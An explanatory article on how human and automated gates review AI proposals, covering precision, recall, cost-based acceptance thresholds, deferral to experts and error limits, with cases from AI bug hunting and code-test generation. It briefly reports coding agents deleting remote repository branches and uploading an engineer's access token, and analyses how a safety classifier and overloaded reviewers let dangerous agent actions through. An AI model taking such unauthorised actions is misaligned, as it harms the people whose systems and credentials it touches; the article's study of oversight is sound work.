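# Human review of what AI proposes: acceptance thresholds, false positives and reviewer attention

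## What a gate is and what its errors are called

In human review of AI output, a person checks what a model proposes before anyone relies on it. Models now propose bug reports, code changes, mathematical proofs, diagnoses, commands to run on a computer and matches between faces, faster than people can read them. The operator, the organisation or person that deploys the model and decides what happens to its output, has to choose how thoroughly a proposal is checked, who or what checks it, and how sure the checker must be before letting it through. The vocabulary for these decisions comes mostly from statistics, and different fields use it in conflicting ways.

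### One bug report, from proposal to use

In early 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown security flaws in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. After twenty minutes the model reported a "use after free" bug in the browser's JavaScript engine. In this kind of bug, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and an attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data. The bug report was a candidate, which is anything a model puts forward for acceptance, whether a finding, patch, proof, match or action.

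The model's claim could be checked independently. Memory errors are unusually easy to check by machine, because a tool called AddressSanitizer watches a program as it runs and either registers an illegal memory access or does not. An Anthropic researcher then reproduced the bug on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues did the same. The team filed a report in Mozilla's issue tracker, with a patch that Claude had written and the team had checked. Mozilla's engineers made their own assessment, and fixes for most of the issues Anthropic reported reached hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148.

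A gate is a step, automated or human, that passes a candidate on or stops it. For this report, AddressSanitizer was an automated gate, and the three researchers and Mozilla's own engineers were human ones. By the time Anthropic had validated and filed this one bug, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without validating each one, and Anthropic sent 112 reports in all. In effect, Mozilla removed the researchers' gate and relied on AddressSanitizer and its own engineers.

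Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of its wider search through open-source software, where many more candidates are waiting for human review. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, and software maintainers had patched 629. Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. The qualifier is needed because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers wanted the unfiltered list.

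### Two ways to be wrong

A gate has a threshold, the probability or score above which it passes a candidate on. The threshold can be a number that an engineer sets. For a human reviewer, it is how convinced they need to be before signing off, though few could state it as a number. It can also be an instruction. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI whose strictness developers can adjust in plain words, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

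Whatever the threshold, the gate can make two kinds of error:

- A false positive is a bad candidate that the gate passes on.
- A false negative is a good candidate that the gate stops.

Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Help Net Security in *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that Mozilla had fewer than 15 false positives when it built its own pipeline. In most of them, the model had triggered the problem by changing a precondition, such as switching on a setting meant for testing. The automated gate registered a violation, but the candidate was not a real bug.

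False negatives are harder to find, because people rarely go back through what a gate stopped. They show up in experiments where somebody already knows the right answers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of using a language model to sort security alerts, and the best one dismissed 40.4% of the alerts from real attacks.

Three proportions describe a gate's performance. Precision is the share of passed candidates that are good. Recall is the share of good candidates that the gate passes. The base rate is the share of good candidates among all those proposed to the gate. When candidates pass through several gates in sequence, the precision of one gate is the base rate of the next. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, so 94.2% is both the precision of all the screening before the firms and the base rate for the firms' reviewers.

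Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls the 94.2% a "true positive rate", an unfortunate label because in statistics the phrase normally means recall. The recall of the firms' gate is unknown, and measuring it would require re-examining the 367 findings they rejected. The same difficulty affects almost every published recall figure. Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's recall on bugs people had already identified, and acknowledge that such a test cannot show whether new findings are correct.

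All of these numbers also depend on what counts as good. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Claude rated as high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. Precision is therefore 91% for an operator who wants any real flaw and 62% for one who wants only serious flaws. The dashboard uses a generous definition that counts a finding as good even if someone had already reported the bug or the maintainer does not intend to fix it.

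In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) doubts the confirmation rate. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability intelligence, notes that about five months into the project Anthropic's ledger held 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and 202 fixed ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details produces a new entry. His other comparison, which is harder to explain away, covers findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

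### What comes after the gate

The price of a false positive depends on what the next stage is. If it is a person, the price is that person's time. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, developers check the warnings of an automated code scanner by hand. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, put the effort at 10 to 20 minutes per warning. Their sample held 433 warnings, of which 328 were false, so the false ones alone would take somewhere between 55 and 109 hours of work. (The candidates there came from a conventional scanner instead of a language model, which makes no difference to the arithmetic.)

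Other reports take far longer. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that each report to the curl project takes hours to days. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a report to QEMU, an open-source emulator, that ran to nearly 4,000 words and included its own test program. With some time, a reader can work out that feeding junk to the receiving end of a migration makes it abort. Bennée could not tell whether this was a critical issue and expected that a migration expert would have to look. The volunteers could save effort by discarding doubtful reports unread, but they worry about false negatives, the genuine bugs they would miss among so many reports.

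If an accepted candidate goes straight into use, no later reviewer can catch the mistake. The downstream cost is the harm or expense that follows when someone accepts a bad candidate and acts on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proposes actions that take effect as soon as they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from an internal incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

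### Classifiers that count the other way round

The same document reports error rates for the classifier that Anthropic built to stop such actions, but its terms are the reverse of those for a gate on candidates. The classifier is meant to detect danger, so a "positive" is an action it flags as dangerous. Its "false positive" is a harmless action blocked, which for a gate is a good candidate stopped, or a false negative. Its "false negative" is a dangerous action allowed to run, which for a gate is a bad candidate passed on, or a false positive.

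Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4%, meaning the gate stops 0.4% of good actions, and a false negative rate of 17%, meaning it passes 17% of bad ones. Its recall on good actions is therefore 99.6%. The 17% is the worrying number, but Anthropic calls this error a "false negative", the name a reviewer of bug reports would give to the less alarming error. The 17% is also based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

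The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and lets through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower, more careful stage then reviews only the actions the filter flagged. It releases most of the harmless ones, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also releases some dangerous ones, which raises the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%.

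Both conventions are valid, and Du and colleagues score their gates in both. One of their gates combines a language model, Claude Opus 4, with conventional program analysis. It has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.88 when scored on real bugs. When it is scored on false alarms, so that correctly discarding one counts as a success, its precision is 0.96 and its recall is 0.94. The gate passes about 92 real bugs and 19 false alarms, and it stops about 309 false alarms and 13 real bugs. It is therefore accurate to say either that it eliminates 94% of false alarms or that it loses one real bug in eight.

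### The same gate on a different stream

Precision, the share of passed candidates that are good, depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the gate. Suppose a gate passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, and a model proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are good. The gate passes 45 of the 50 good candidates and 95 of the 950 bad ones. Precision is therefore 45 out of 140, or 32%, and about two thirds of the candidates that the next person reviews are bad.

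If instead 30% of the 1,000 candidates are good, the same gate passes 270 of the 300 good ones and 70 of the 700 bad ones, so its precision is 79%.

In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and a share $f$ of bad candidates passed,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

This gate is nine times as likely to pass a good candidate as a bad one (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of good to bad by nine. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7. Odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, which means most of the candidates that pass are still bad.

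Base rates vary more in practice than in the example. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scanned 48,682 "skills", packages of code and instructions that extend an AI agent, and checked by hand what their main detectors flagged. They found that 95.0% of the warnings about risky installation commands in a skill's setup instructions were right, compared with 5.1% of the warnings about secrets printed to the screen. The example gate would have 99% precision on the installation warnings and 33% on the warnings about secrets.

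A single stream can also change within months. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects knew AI-written security reports mainly as "slop" in early 2026. By May, Mozilla had fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs that a newer model had found. Mozilla credits better models and better techniques for filtering out the noise. A precision figure from one month may therefore be a poor predictor of precision in the next.

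Accuracy, the share of candidates that a gate classifies correctly, is also misleading when base rates are low. One of the older tools that Du and colleagues tested classified every warning as false. Because 76% of the warnings were false, the tool had 76% accuracy and zero recall.

High base rates cause the opposite problem, because precision can be high even when a gate passes a large share of the bad candidates. Suppose one in every thousand actions that a coding agent proposes is dangerous (an invented figure). Out of 10,000 actions, Anthropic's classifier would pass about 9,950 harmless ones and one or two dangerous ones. Its precision would be 99.98%, even though it lets through 17% of dangerous actions. When nearly all candidates are good, the share of bad candidates that pass is a more useful measure than precision.

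### What a higher threshold buys

Raising a threshold can only remove candidates from the set that passes, so recall stays the same or falls. Precision usually rises, provided the score tends to rank good candidates above bad ones. In one real case, Li and colleagues' scanner flagged 848 skills for code that an attacker might exploit, and manual review confirmed 315. They then tried three automatic checks on the same 848. The candidate counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

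| Check | Good passed | Bad passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 315 | 533 | 37.1% | 100% |
| Filter for known harmless patterns | 314 | 435 | 41.9% | 99.7% |
| Language model reading the lines around the flaw | 285 | 190 | 60.0% | 90.5% |
| Language model reading the whole function | 200 | 101 | 66.5% | 63.5% |

These are three separate checks rather than one check at stricter settings, but they show the same tradeoff, and each step loses more good candidates for every bad one removed. The pattern filter removes 98 bad candidates and loses one good one. Replacing it with the model that reads the surrounding lines removes 245 more bad candidates at a loss of 29 good ones. Moving to the whole-function check removes another 89 bad ones at a loss of 85 good ones. Li and colleagues decided that none of the three could replace a person, and they labelled every case by hand.

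Changing the kind of gate, rather than making it stricter, can raise or lower precision and recall together instead of trading one for the other. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model trained for code review and given access to the whole repository beat an earlier model on both measures. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, two methods that had the model check and revise its own answer were much less precise than asking it a single direct question, and also caught fewer attacks.

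## How costs set the acceptance threshold

How high to set a threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is good. An operator who accepts a good candidate gains a benefit $B$, and one who accepts a bad candidate pays a downstream cost $C$. Discarding the candidate leaves things as they were, which counts as zero. On average, accepting is worth

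$$pB - (1-p)C,$$

and this is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Suppose a model suggests a unit test, a short program that checks whether one piece of code works. A good test saves a developer 40 minutes and a bad one wastes 20 (the figures in both examples are invented). The threshold is 20/(20 + 40), or about 0.33, so the developer should accept some tests that are more likely to be bad than good. If the model instead proposes an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's old backups, that gains the company 50 if it is right and loses it 100,000 if it is wrong, the threshold is 0.9995. Trębacz and colleagues use a similar expression for OpenAI's code reviewer.

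Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for classifiers in general. One of his examples is a large credit card payment, which a bank can rationally refuse even though it is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $C$, so they can be measured in minutes, money or degrees of illness, provided both use the same unit.

Costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a published dataset on bank loans that counts the missed profit as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but doesn't count the profit as a gain when the bank accepts one. This error distorts the bank's total. A related error would change the threshold for the unit test. A developer who counts the 40 minutes both as a gain from accepting a good test and as a loss from discarding one gets a threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.33.

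### Adding a reviewer who is never wrong

The operator can also have the candidate reviewed and accept it only if it is good. The review has a cost $r$ (in the precision formula, $r$ was recall). If the reviewer never makes a mistake, no bad candidate is accepted, and reviewing is worth $pB - r$ on average.

That is better than discarding when $pB > r$, or $p > r/B$. It is better than accepting outright when the expected damage from accepting, $(1-p)C$, is more than $r$, or $p < 1 - r/C$. The review band, the range of probabilities in which human review is worth more than accepting or discarding outright, is therefore

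$$\frac{r}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C}.$$

| | Unit test | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of accepting a good one ($B$) | 40 | 50 |
| Cost of accepting a bad one ($C$) | 20 | 100,000 |
| Cost of a review ($r$) | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold without review | 0.33 | 0.9995 |
| Review band | 0.125 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.9999 |

A unit test with an even chance of being good ($p = 0.5$) is worth 10 on average if the developer accepts it unread and 15 if they review it. At $p = 0.9$, accepting is worth 34 and reviewing 31, because there are few bad tests to catch. For the irreversible action, even at $p = 0.99$, accepting loses about 950 on average, while reviewing gains about 40.

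As the cost of a review, $r$, rises, the band shrinks from both ends towards the threshold that applies without review. It disappears when $r$ reaches $BC/(B+C)$, which is about 13 for the unit test and just under 50 for the irreversible action. When reviewers are scarce, $r$ has to include the value of what they could have reviewed instead, as well as their wages.

The lower bound for the irreversible action is so low that an action with a one in four chance of being right and a potential loss of 100,000 still goes to a reviewer. $C$ does not appear in the lower bound because a perfect reviewer removes the danger completely, so the operator can lose only the price of the review.

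### Chow's rule and the same rule in medicine

This reasoning predates modern machine learning. Chow (1957) designed a system for recognising printed characters by weighting errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and in 1970 he published what engineers now call Chow's rule. In this literature, to "reject" means to decline to decide, often so that a person can, rather than to discard the candidate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule in general form in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The classifier finds the choice with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is greater than the loss assigned to abstaining.

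The operator should send a candidate for review when the expected loss from discarding it, $pB$, and the expected loss from accepting it, $(1-p)C$, are both greater than the cost of review, $r$. If both kinds of error cost 1, this review band runs from $p = r$ to $p = 1-r$, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives for two classes. The band is then empty once $r$ reaches one half. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains this limit by noting that a random guess between two classes costs one half on average, so avoiding a guess is not worth more than that.

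Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send them home or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should do nothing, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Their method is more useful for human review than Chow's because it allows for errors in the test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace part of this method back to 1884, when Peirce calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

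### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer passes a share $h$ of good candidates and a share $a$ of bad ones. A perfect reviewer has $h = 1$ and $a = 0$. Reviewing is now worth

$$phB - (1-p)aC - r.$$

The benefit comes only from the good candidates that the reviewer passes, and the operator still pays $C$ for the bad ones that slip through. Setting this above zero shows when reviewing is better than discarding:

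$$p > \frac{aC + r}{hB + aC}.$$

Setting it above $pB - (1-p)C$ shows when reviewing is better than accepting:

$$p < \frac{(1-a)C - r}{(1-a)C + (1-h)B}.$$

Böttcher and Felder give the same two bounds in medical notation. The table shows how the band changes in the two cases as the reviewer misses more bad candidates, assuming the reviewer still passes every good one.

| Bad candidates the reviewer passes ($a$) | Band for the unit test | Band for the irreversible action |
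|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.9999 |
| 1% | 0.129 to 0.747 | 0.962 to 0.9999 |
| 20% | 0.205 to 0.688 | 0.99800 to 0.99988 |
| 50% | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.99920 to 0.99980 |
| 86% | none | none |

For the unit test, the band narrows gradually. For the irreversible action, a reviewer who misses one bad action in a hundred raises the lower bound from 0.2 to 0.96. If an action has an even chance of being right, the review leaves a 0.5% chance of losing 100,000, which is an expected loss of 500, while the expected benefit is only 25. Sending doubtful irreversible actions to a person therefore makes sense only if that person almost never lets a bad one through. Otherwise the operator should discard them.

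Reviewers can also reject good candidates, which mainly lowers the top of the band. If the reviewer of unit tests passes 20% of bad tests and only 90% of good ones, the band runs from 0.225 to 0.55. Above 0.55, the reviewer rejects so many good tests that the developer does better to accept every test unread.

The last row of the table uses $a = 0.86$, a figure measured in reviewers. For the irreversible action, reviewing is better than discarding only when the probability is above 0.99954, and better than accepting only when it is below 0.99929. No probability meets both conditions, so review is never the best choice.

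Suppose 4 of 10,000 proposed actions are bad. Accepting them all gains about 500,000 and costs 400,000, so it is worth doing. Reviewing them costs 100,000 and stops, on average, about half of one bad action, which saves only 56,000. If 10 of the 10,000 are bad, the reviewer stops 1.4 of them on average, which saves 140,000 and covers the cost of the review. But the 8.6 bad actions that still get through cost 860,000, far more than the 500,000 the good ones bring in, so the operator should discard the whole batch. In this example, whenever bad actions are common enough for review to cover its cost, too many get past the reviewer for the batch to be worth accepting.

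A reviewer who passes everything is the extreme case. The outcome is the same as accepting without review, minus $r$.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how doctors can derive both test thresholds from likelihood ratios, which compare how often a result occurs in people with and without the disease. The operator can assess a reviewer's verdict in the same way. A pass from the 86% reviewer is only 1.16 times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, so it raises the odds that the action is good from 999 to 1 to about 1,160 to 1. With these costs the operator needs odds of 2,000 to 1, so the pass doesn't make the action acceptable.

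Böttcher and Felder also show that a test is worth most at the threshold where the doctor would otherwise be indifferent between treating and not treating. In the notation used here, this gives a simple condition for the band to exist:

$$r < (h - a)\,\frac{BC}{B+C}.$$

The factor $h - a$ measures how well the reviewer tells good candidates from bad. For the irreversible action, a reviewer who passes every good candidate must also stop more than 20% of the bad ones, or review is not worth using at any probability. For the unit test, the reviewer must stop more than 37.5%, because a review costs more there relative to what it can save.

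Adding more reviewers of the same quality does not help. Two who judge independently would together stop 26% of bad irreversible actions, but the cost of review would nearly double, and the condition would then require them to stop 40%. Each further reviewer catches fewer bad actions than the one before and adds about the same cost.

### Choosing which candidates the reviewer sees

The shares $h$ and $a$ are averages, but a reviewer may be excellent on memory errors and poor on cryptography. Chow's rule doesn't account for these differences because it assigns every rejection the same cost. Research on "learning to defer" replaces that fixed cost with an estimate of how well the reviewer will do on each case.

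Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) derives the rule for the case where all errors cost the same. The system should hand over a case when the model's confidence in its best answer is no higher than the probability that the expert is right. If consulting the expert costs something, the operator first subtracts that cost from the expert's probability. Suppose the model is 70% confident about each of two bug reports, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time on reports like the first and 60% on reports like the second. Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 sends both to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag's rule sends only the first, where the reviewer is better than the model. According to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), a system should defer when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

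In experiments with three types of decision-maker, *Predict Responsibly* (2017) found that models that learned to defer were more accurate than models trained only to reject, whatever share of cases they handed over. For the models trained only to reject, the first 10% of cases handed over were not much better chosen than the last 10%.

Training the model and the deferral rule together can also improve results. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert classifies one group perfectly and the model is too simple to handle both. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and performs badly on each. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to just the second group, with the first left to the expert.

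Reviewers can be worth consulting even when the model makes the best possible use of what it sees. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that a person may have information the model lacks. For example, when a bug report depends on switching on a certain setting, a Mozilla engineer may know that the setting exists only for testing. An operator can sometimes get the reviewer more information, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a fee for each source of advice as well as for each expert. An expert who is a poor choice without advice can become the best one if the advice reduces their expected errors by enough to cover its fee and close the gap with the other experts.

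All of this requires knowing how good the reviewer is on each kind of case, which is harder to learn than how good they are on average. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where experts can become overloaded and human feedback arrives late and only on some cases. The system's estimates can also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time, so the comparison uses the expert's current reliability.

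### When the probabilities are wrong

Every formula so far assumes that the operator knows $p$. In practice $p$ is a model's score, which can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated. For example, about 80% of the candidates with a score of 0.8 should be good. Hendrickx and colleagues say that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, and they prefer to choose the threshold from a classifier's error rates at different settings. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also found that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that knowing the probabilities exactly is impossible in practice.

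These objections are serious for some applications and barely matter for others. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold a probability falls. With a rejection cost of 0.2, it does not matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Mistakes near a threshold also do little harm. If a developer accepts a unit test at a score of 0.76 when its true probability is 0.65, the skipped review would have been worth only 2 minutes.

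Miscalibration is much more expensive for the irreversible action. Suppose a score of 0.9999 really means 0.999. Accepting such an action without review then costs about 90 more, on average, than sending it to a perfect reviewer. The mistake would also be hard to discover, because someone would have to check about 30,000 of these actions and find no bad ones to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is bad. Most operators therefore can't realistically accept such an action without review, and have to choose between reviewing it and discarding it.

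Scores can also lose their calibration when the stream of candidates changes. Elkan gives a correction for when only the base rate changes. Suppose a model was trained on a stream in which 30% of unit tests were good, and the share then falls to 5%. After the correction, a test that scored 0.8 has about a 0.33 probability of being good. The developer would previously have accepted it unread, but it now belongs near the middle of the review band.

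A band of scores also misses candidates unlike anything in the model's training data, because these can have high scores. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably choose between answers, from novelty, where the case is too different from earlier ones for the model's answer to be reliable. The operator should therefore check separately how unusual each candidate is and send the unusual ones for review whatever their score.

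### Costs that nobody knows

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* says that cost information is usually unknown in practice. How much this matters depends on the reviewer. Suppose $C$, the cost of a bad irreversible action, could be anywhere from 10,000 to 1,000,000. With a perfect reviewer, the lower bound stays at 0.2 and the upper bound is at least 0.999, so the operator can review nearly everything without estimating $C$ more precisely. If the reviewer misses 1% of bad actions, the lower bound could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.996, so an operator with a fallible reviewer needs a much better estimate of $C$.

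*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the costs chosen. Turan scored 125 actions proposed by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult. He assigned a cost of 50 to letting the worst kind of action run and a cost of 1 to a false alarm. The policy with the lowest cost was to send almost every action to a person. Turan acknowledges that he chose this ratio himself and that a less extreme one would have changed the result.

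The value of $p$ also depends on what reviewers count as "good". Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers with different tolerance for risk could plausibly disagree in the same way. If they do, the operator has to decide whose standard to use before doing any of the arithmetic.

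### Candidates that affect each other

The formulas also treat each candidate in isolation. The second report of a bug is worth almost nothing once the first has led to a fix, so $B$ depends on what the operator has already accepted. Errors can come in groups as well. If a model's analysis of how a program uses memory is wrong, it may produce fifty bad reports for the same reason, and a reviewer who misses the error once is likely to miss it again.

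Reviews also affect each other. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse, so sending one more candidate raises $a$ for those that follow. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people. But if real reviewers get worse with volume, an operator cannot work out the band one candidate at a time, because its width depends on how many candidates fall inside it.

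### Harms that are hard to price

Elkan's costs must be comparable, though they can be measured in something other than money. Franc and colleagues note that comparing the costs of an error and a rejection is difficult when they are measured in different physical units. Health economists deal with this by converting health benefits into money. Böttcher and Felder measure the benefit of a treatment in years of healthy life, multiply it by what the decision-maker is willing to pay for such a year, and subtract the cost of treatment.

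It is much less clear how to weigh a wrongful arrest against ten minutes of a reviewer's time. Courts award compensation for wrongful arrests, but people do not agree to be arrested in exchange for it. The operator also pays for the reviewer's time, while someone else faces the arrest. Minimising the total cost therefore lets the operator save money by putting others at risk, as long as the savings outweigh the estimated harm. Some people would accept that when the risk is a delayed parcel, but not when it is an arrest.

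### Fixing the error rate first

The main alternative to minimising expected cost comes from the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. The operator first sets $\alpha$, the largest share of bad candidates that the gate may pass, and then looks for the gate that passes the most good candidates within that limit. Minimising expected cost gives no explicit control over that share. According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), the best gate under the Neyman-Pearson approach is again a threshold on the probability that a candidate is good.

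*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) recommends the approach when avoiding one kind of error is essential, even at the expense of the other. Limits can also be easier to choose than costs. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues this for sorting patients by severity, where more categories mean more costs to set.

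The limit applies to future candidates, whose error rate nobody can observe in advance. *Imbalanced classification* warns that a gate tuned to pass exactly 1% of the bad candidates in a sample may well pass more in use. A safer method sets the threshold from the ranked scores of known bad candidates, in the simplest version at the highest score. With 299 known bad candidates, the operator can then be 95% confident that the gate will pass no more than 1% of similar ones. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000, which may be hard to find if bad candidates are rare.

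An operator can also limit the share of errors among accepted candidates, which is different from a Neyman–Pearson limit on the share of bad candidates accepted. The earlier example gate passes 10% of bad candidates, so it stays within a Neyman–Pearson limit of 10% on any stream, but its precision drops sharply when good candidates are rare. A developer who reads every accepted candidate cares about precision. In face matching, the bad candidates are innocent people, and a Neyman–Pearson limit restricts each person's risk of a false match per comparison but not the total number of people flagged. At a limit of 0.1%, a million comparisons with innocent people could still produce a thousand false matches.

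Franc and colleagues prove that limiting the average loss on accepted predictions leads to the same form of rule as assigning a cost to rejection, so any threshold can be converted back into a ratio of costs. If a limit leads to a threshold of 0.98 for acceptance without review, the operator is acting as if the harm from one bad acceptance were 49 times the benefit of a good one. If that ratio seems absurd, the operator has a reason to reconsider the limit.

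An error limit is of little use for the unit test, since both losses are measured in minutes and fall on the same developer. It makes more sense where the harm is severe, falls on outsiders and has no agreed price, and where a law or contract can specify a tolerable rate. The gate must be able to meet that rate and still be useful. When Turan set the limit at zero dangerous actions allowed without review, the gate also had to send nearly 100% of the safe actions to a person.

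## What a false positive costs in different applications

So far the downstream cost, $C$, has been a single number. To estimate it, an operator has to ask who bears the consequences of a bad candidate, whether anyone can undo the damage, how long the error stays hidden, whether later work builds on it, and how much it reduces people's trust in the next candidate.

### The parts of the cost

An operator who bears only part of the loss from a false positive will tend to set the threshold too low. The developer in the earlier example gains 40 minutes from a good unit test and loses 20 on a bad one, so they accept any test whose probability of being good is above 0.33. If a bad test also hides a bug that takes up 380 minutes of another team's time, $C$ for the whole company is 400 and the threshold should be 0.91. The developer still uses 0.33 because they don't lose those 380 minutes themselves.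 Open-source projects have the same problem with AI-written security reports. The maintainers of curl spend hours or days on a report, and the sender bears almost none of that time.

If someone can undo the mistake, $C$ is only the cost of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime. Operators can sometimes make an action reversible in advance. The threshold for deleting the company's old backups was 0.9995 because a wrong deletion cost 100,000. If the company first moves the backups to an archive for a month, and restoring them costs 100, the threshold falls to about 0.67. Making a dangerous action reversible can be cheaper than finding a better reviewer.

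The archive helps only if somebody notices the mistake within the month. Developers notice at once when a patch stops a program from compiling, but other errors stay hidden and do more damage the longer they last. If a bad unit test always passes, developers will take it as evidence that each later change to the code works, until someone reads the test.

Errors can also accumulate when new candidates build on accepted ones. If each step in a chain of 50 has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one step is wrong. A 2% error rate may be acceptable for 50 separate suggestions but not for a 50-step proof, where one false step can invalidate the conclusion.

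The loss of trust is the easiest cost to leave out, because it falls on candidates that don't exist yet. Suppose a tool saves a developer 300 minutes a week, and each false alarm adds one percentage point to the chance that they switch it off for good. Over a year of 50 working weeks, the tool is worth 15,000 minutes, so one false alarm early in the year costs about 150 minutes in expected savings. The five minutes that the developer spent dismissing it are a small part of the total. (These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real effect of one more false alarm.)

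### Meta's tests, which take minutes to dismiss

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write tests to catch bugs in code changes before the changes go live. It runs overnight on the previous day's riskiest changes. In the more successful of two versions, a language model infers what the engineer was trying to do and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. For each of these, it writes a faulty version of the old code and a test that would expose the fault. The system then runs the test on the engineer's change.

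A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code is a candidate. It shows that some behaviour has changed, but the engineer may have meant to change it, or the test itself may be broken. Most code changes contain no bug, so most of these candidates are false positives.

Of 22,126 tests that Meta generated with five methods, only 231 passed on the old code and failed on the new. Automated assessors, some language models and some rule-based, then scored such failures, and discarding those with the lowest scores cut human review by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe that this discarded no real bugs, but they did not measure it.

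Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team messaged 41 engineers about suspicious changes in behaviour. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have led to serious failures in systems that billions of people use. (The counts come from different periods, so the 41 messages are not a selection from the 231 failing tests.)

The precision of the messages was therefore 19.5%, though with only 41 messages the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. The engineers told the team that dismissing a message took only a few minutes. Most engineers would refuse to use a tool that was wrong four times out of five if each mistake took up an afternoon. At five minutes each, all 41 messages took under three and a half hours, so finding the eight real bugs had to save about 26 minutes per bug, on average, to be worthwhile. Even if the true precision were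 10%, each bug would have to save only 50 minutes. Averting one serious failure would very likely save many times that.

The 19.5% figure is also an average, whereas a threshold is the lowest odds a candidate can have and still pass. Some of the 41 messages probably had much worse odds than one in five when the team sent them, and may still have been worth sending.

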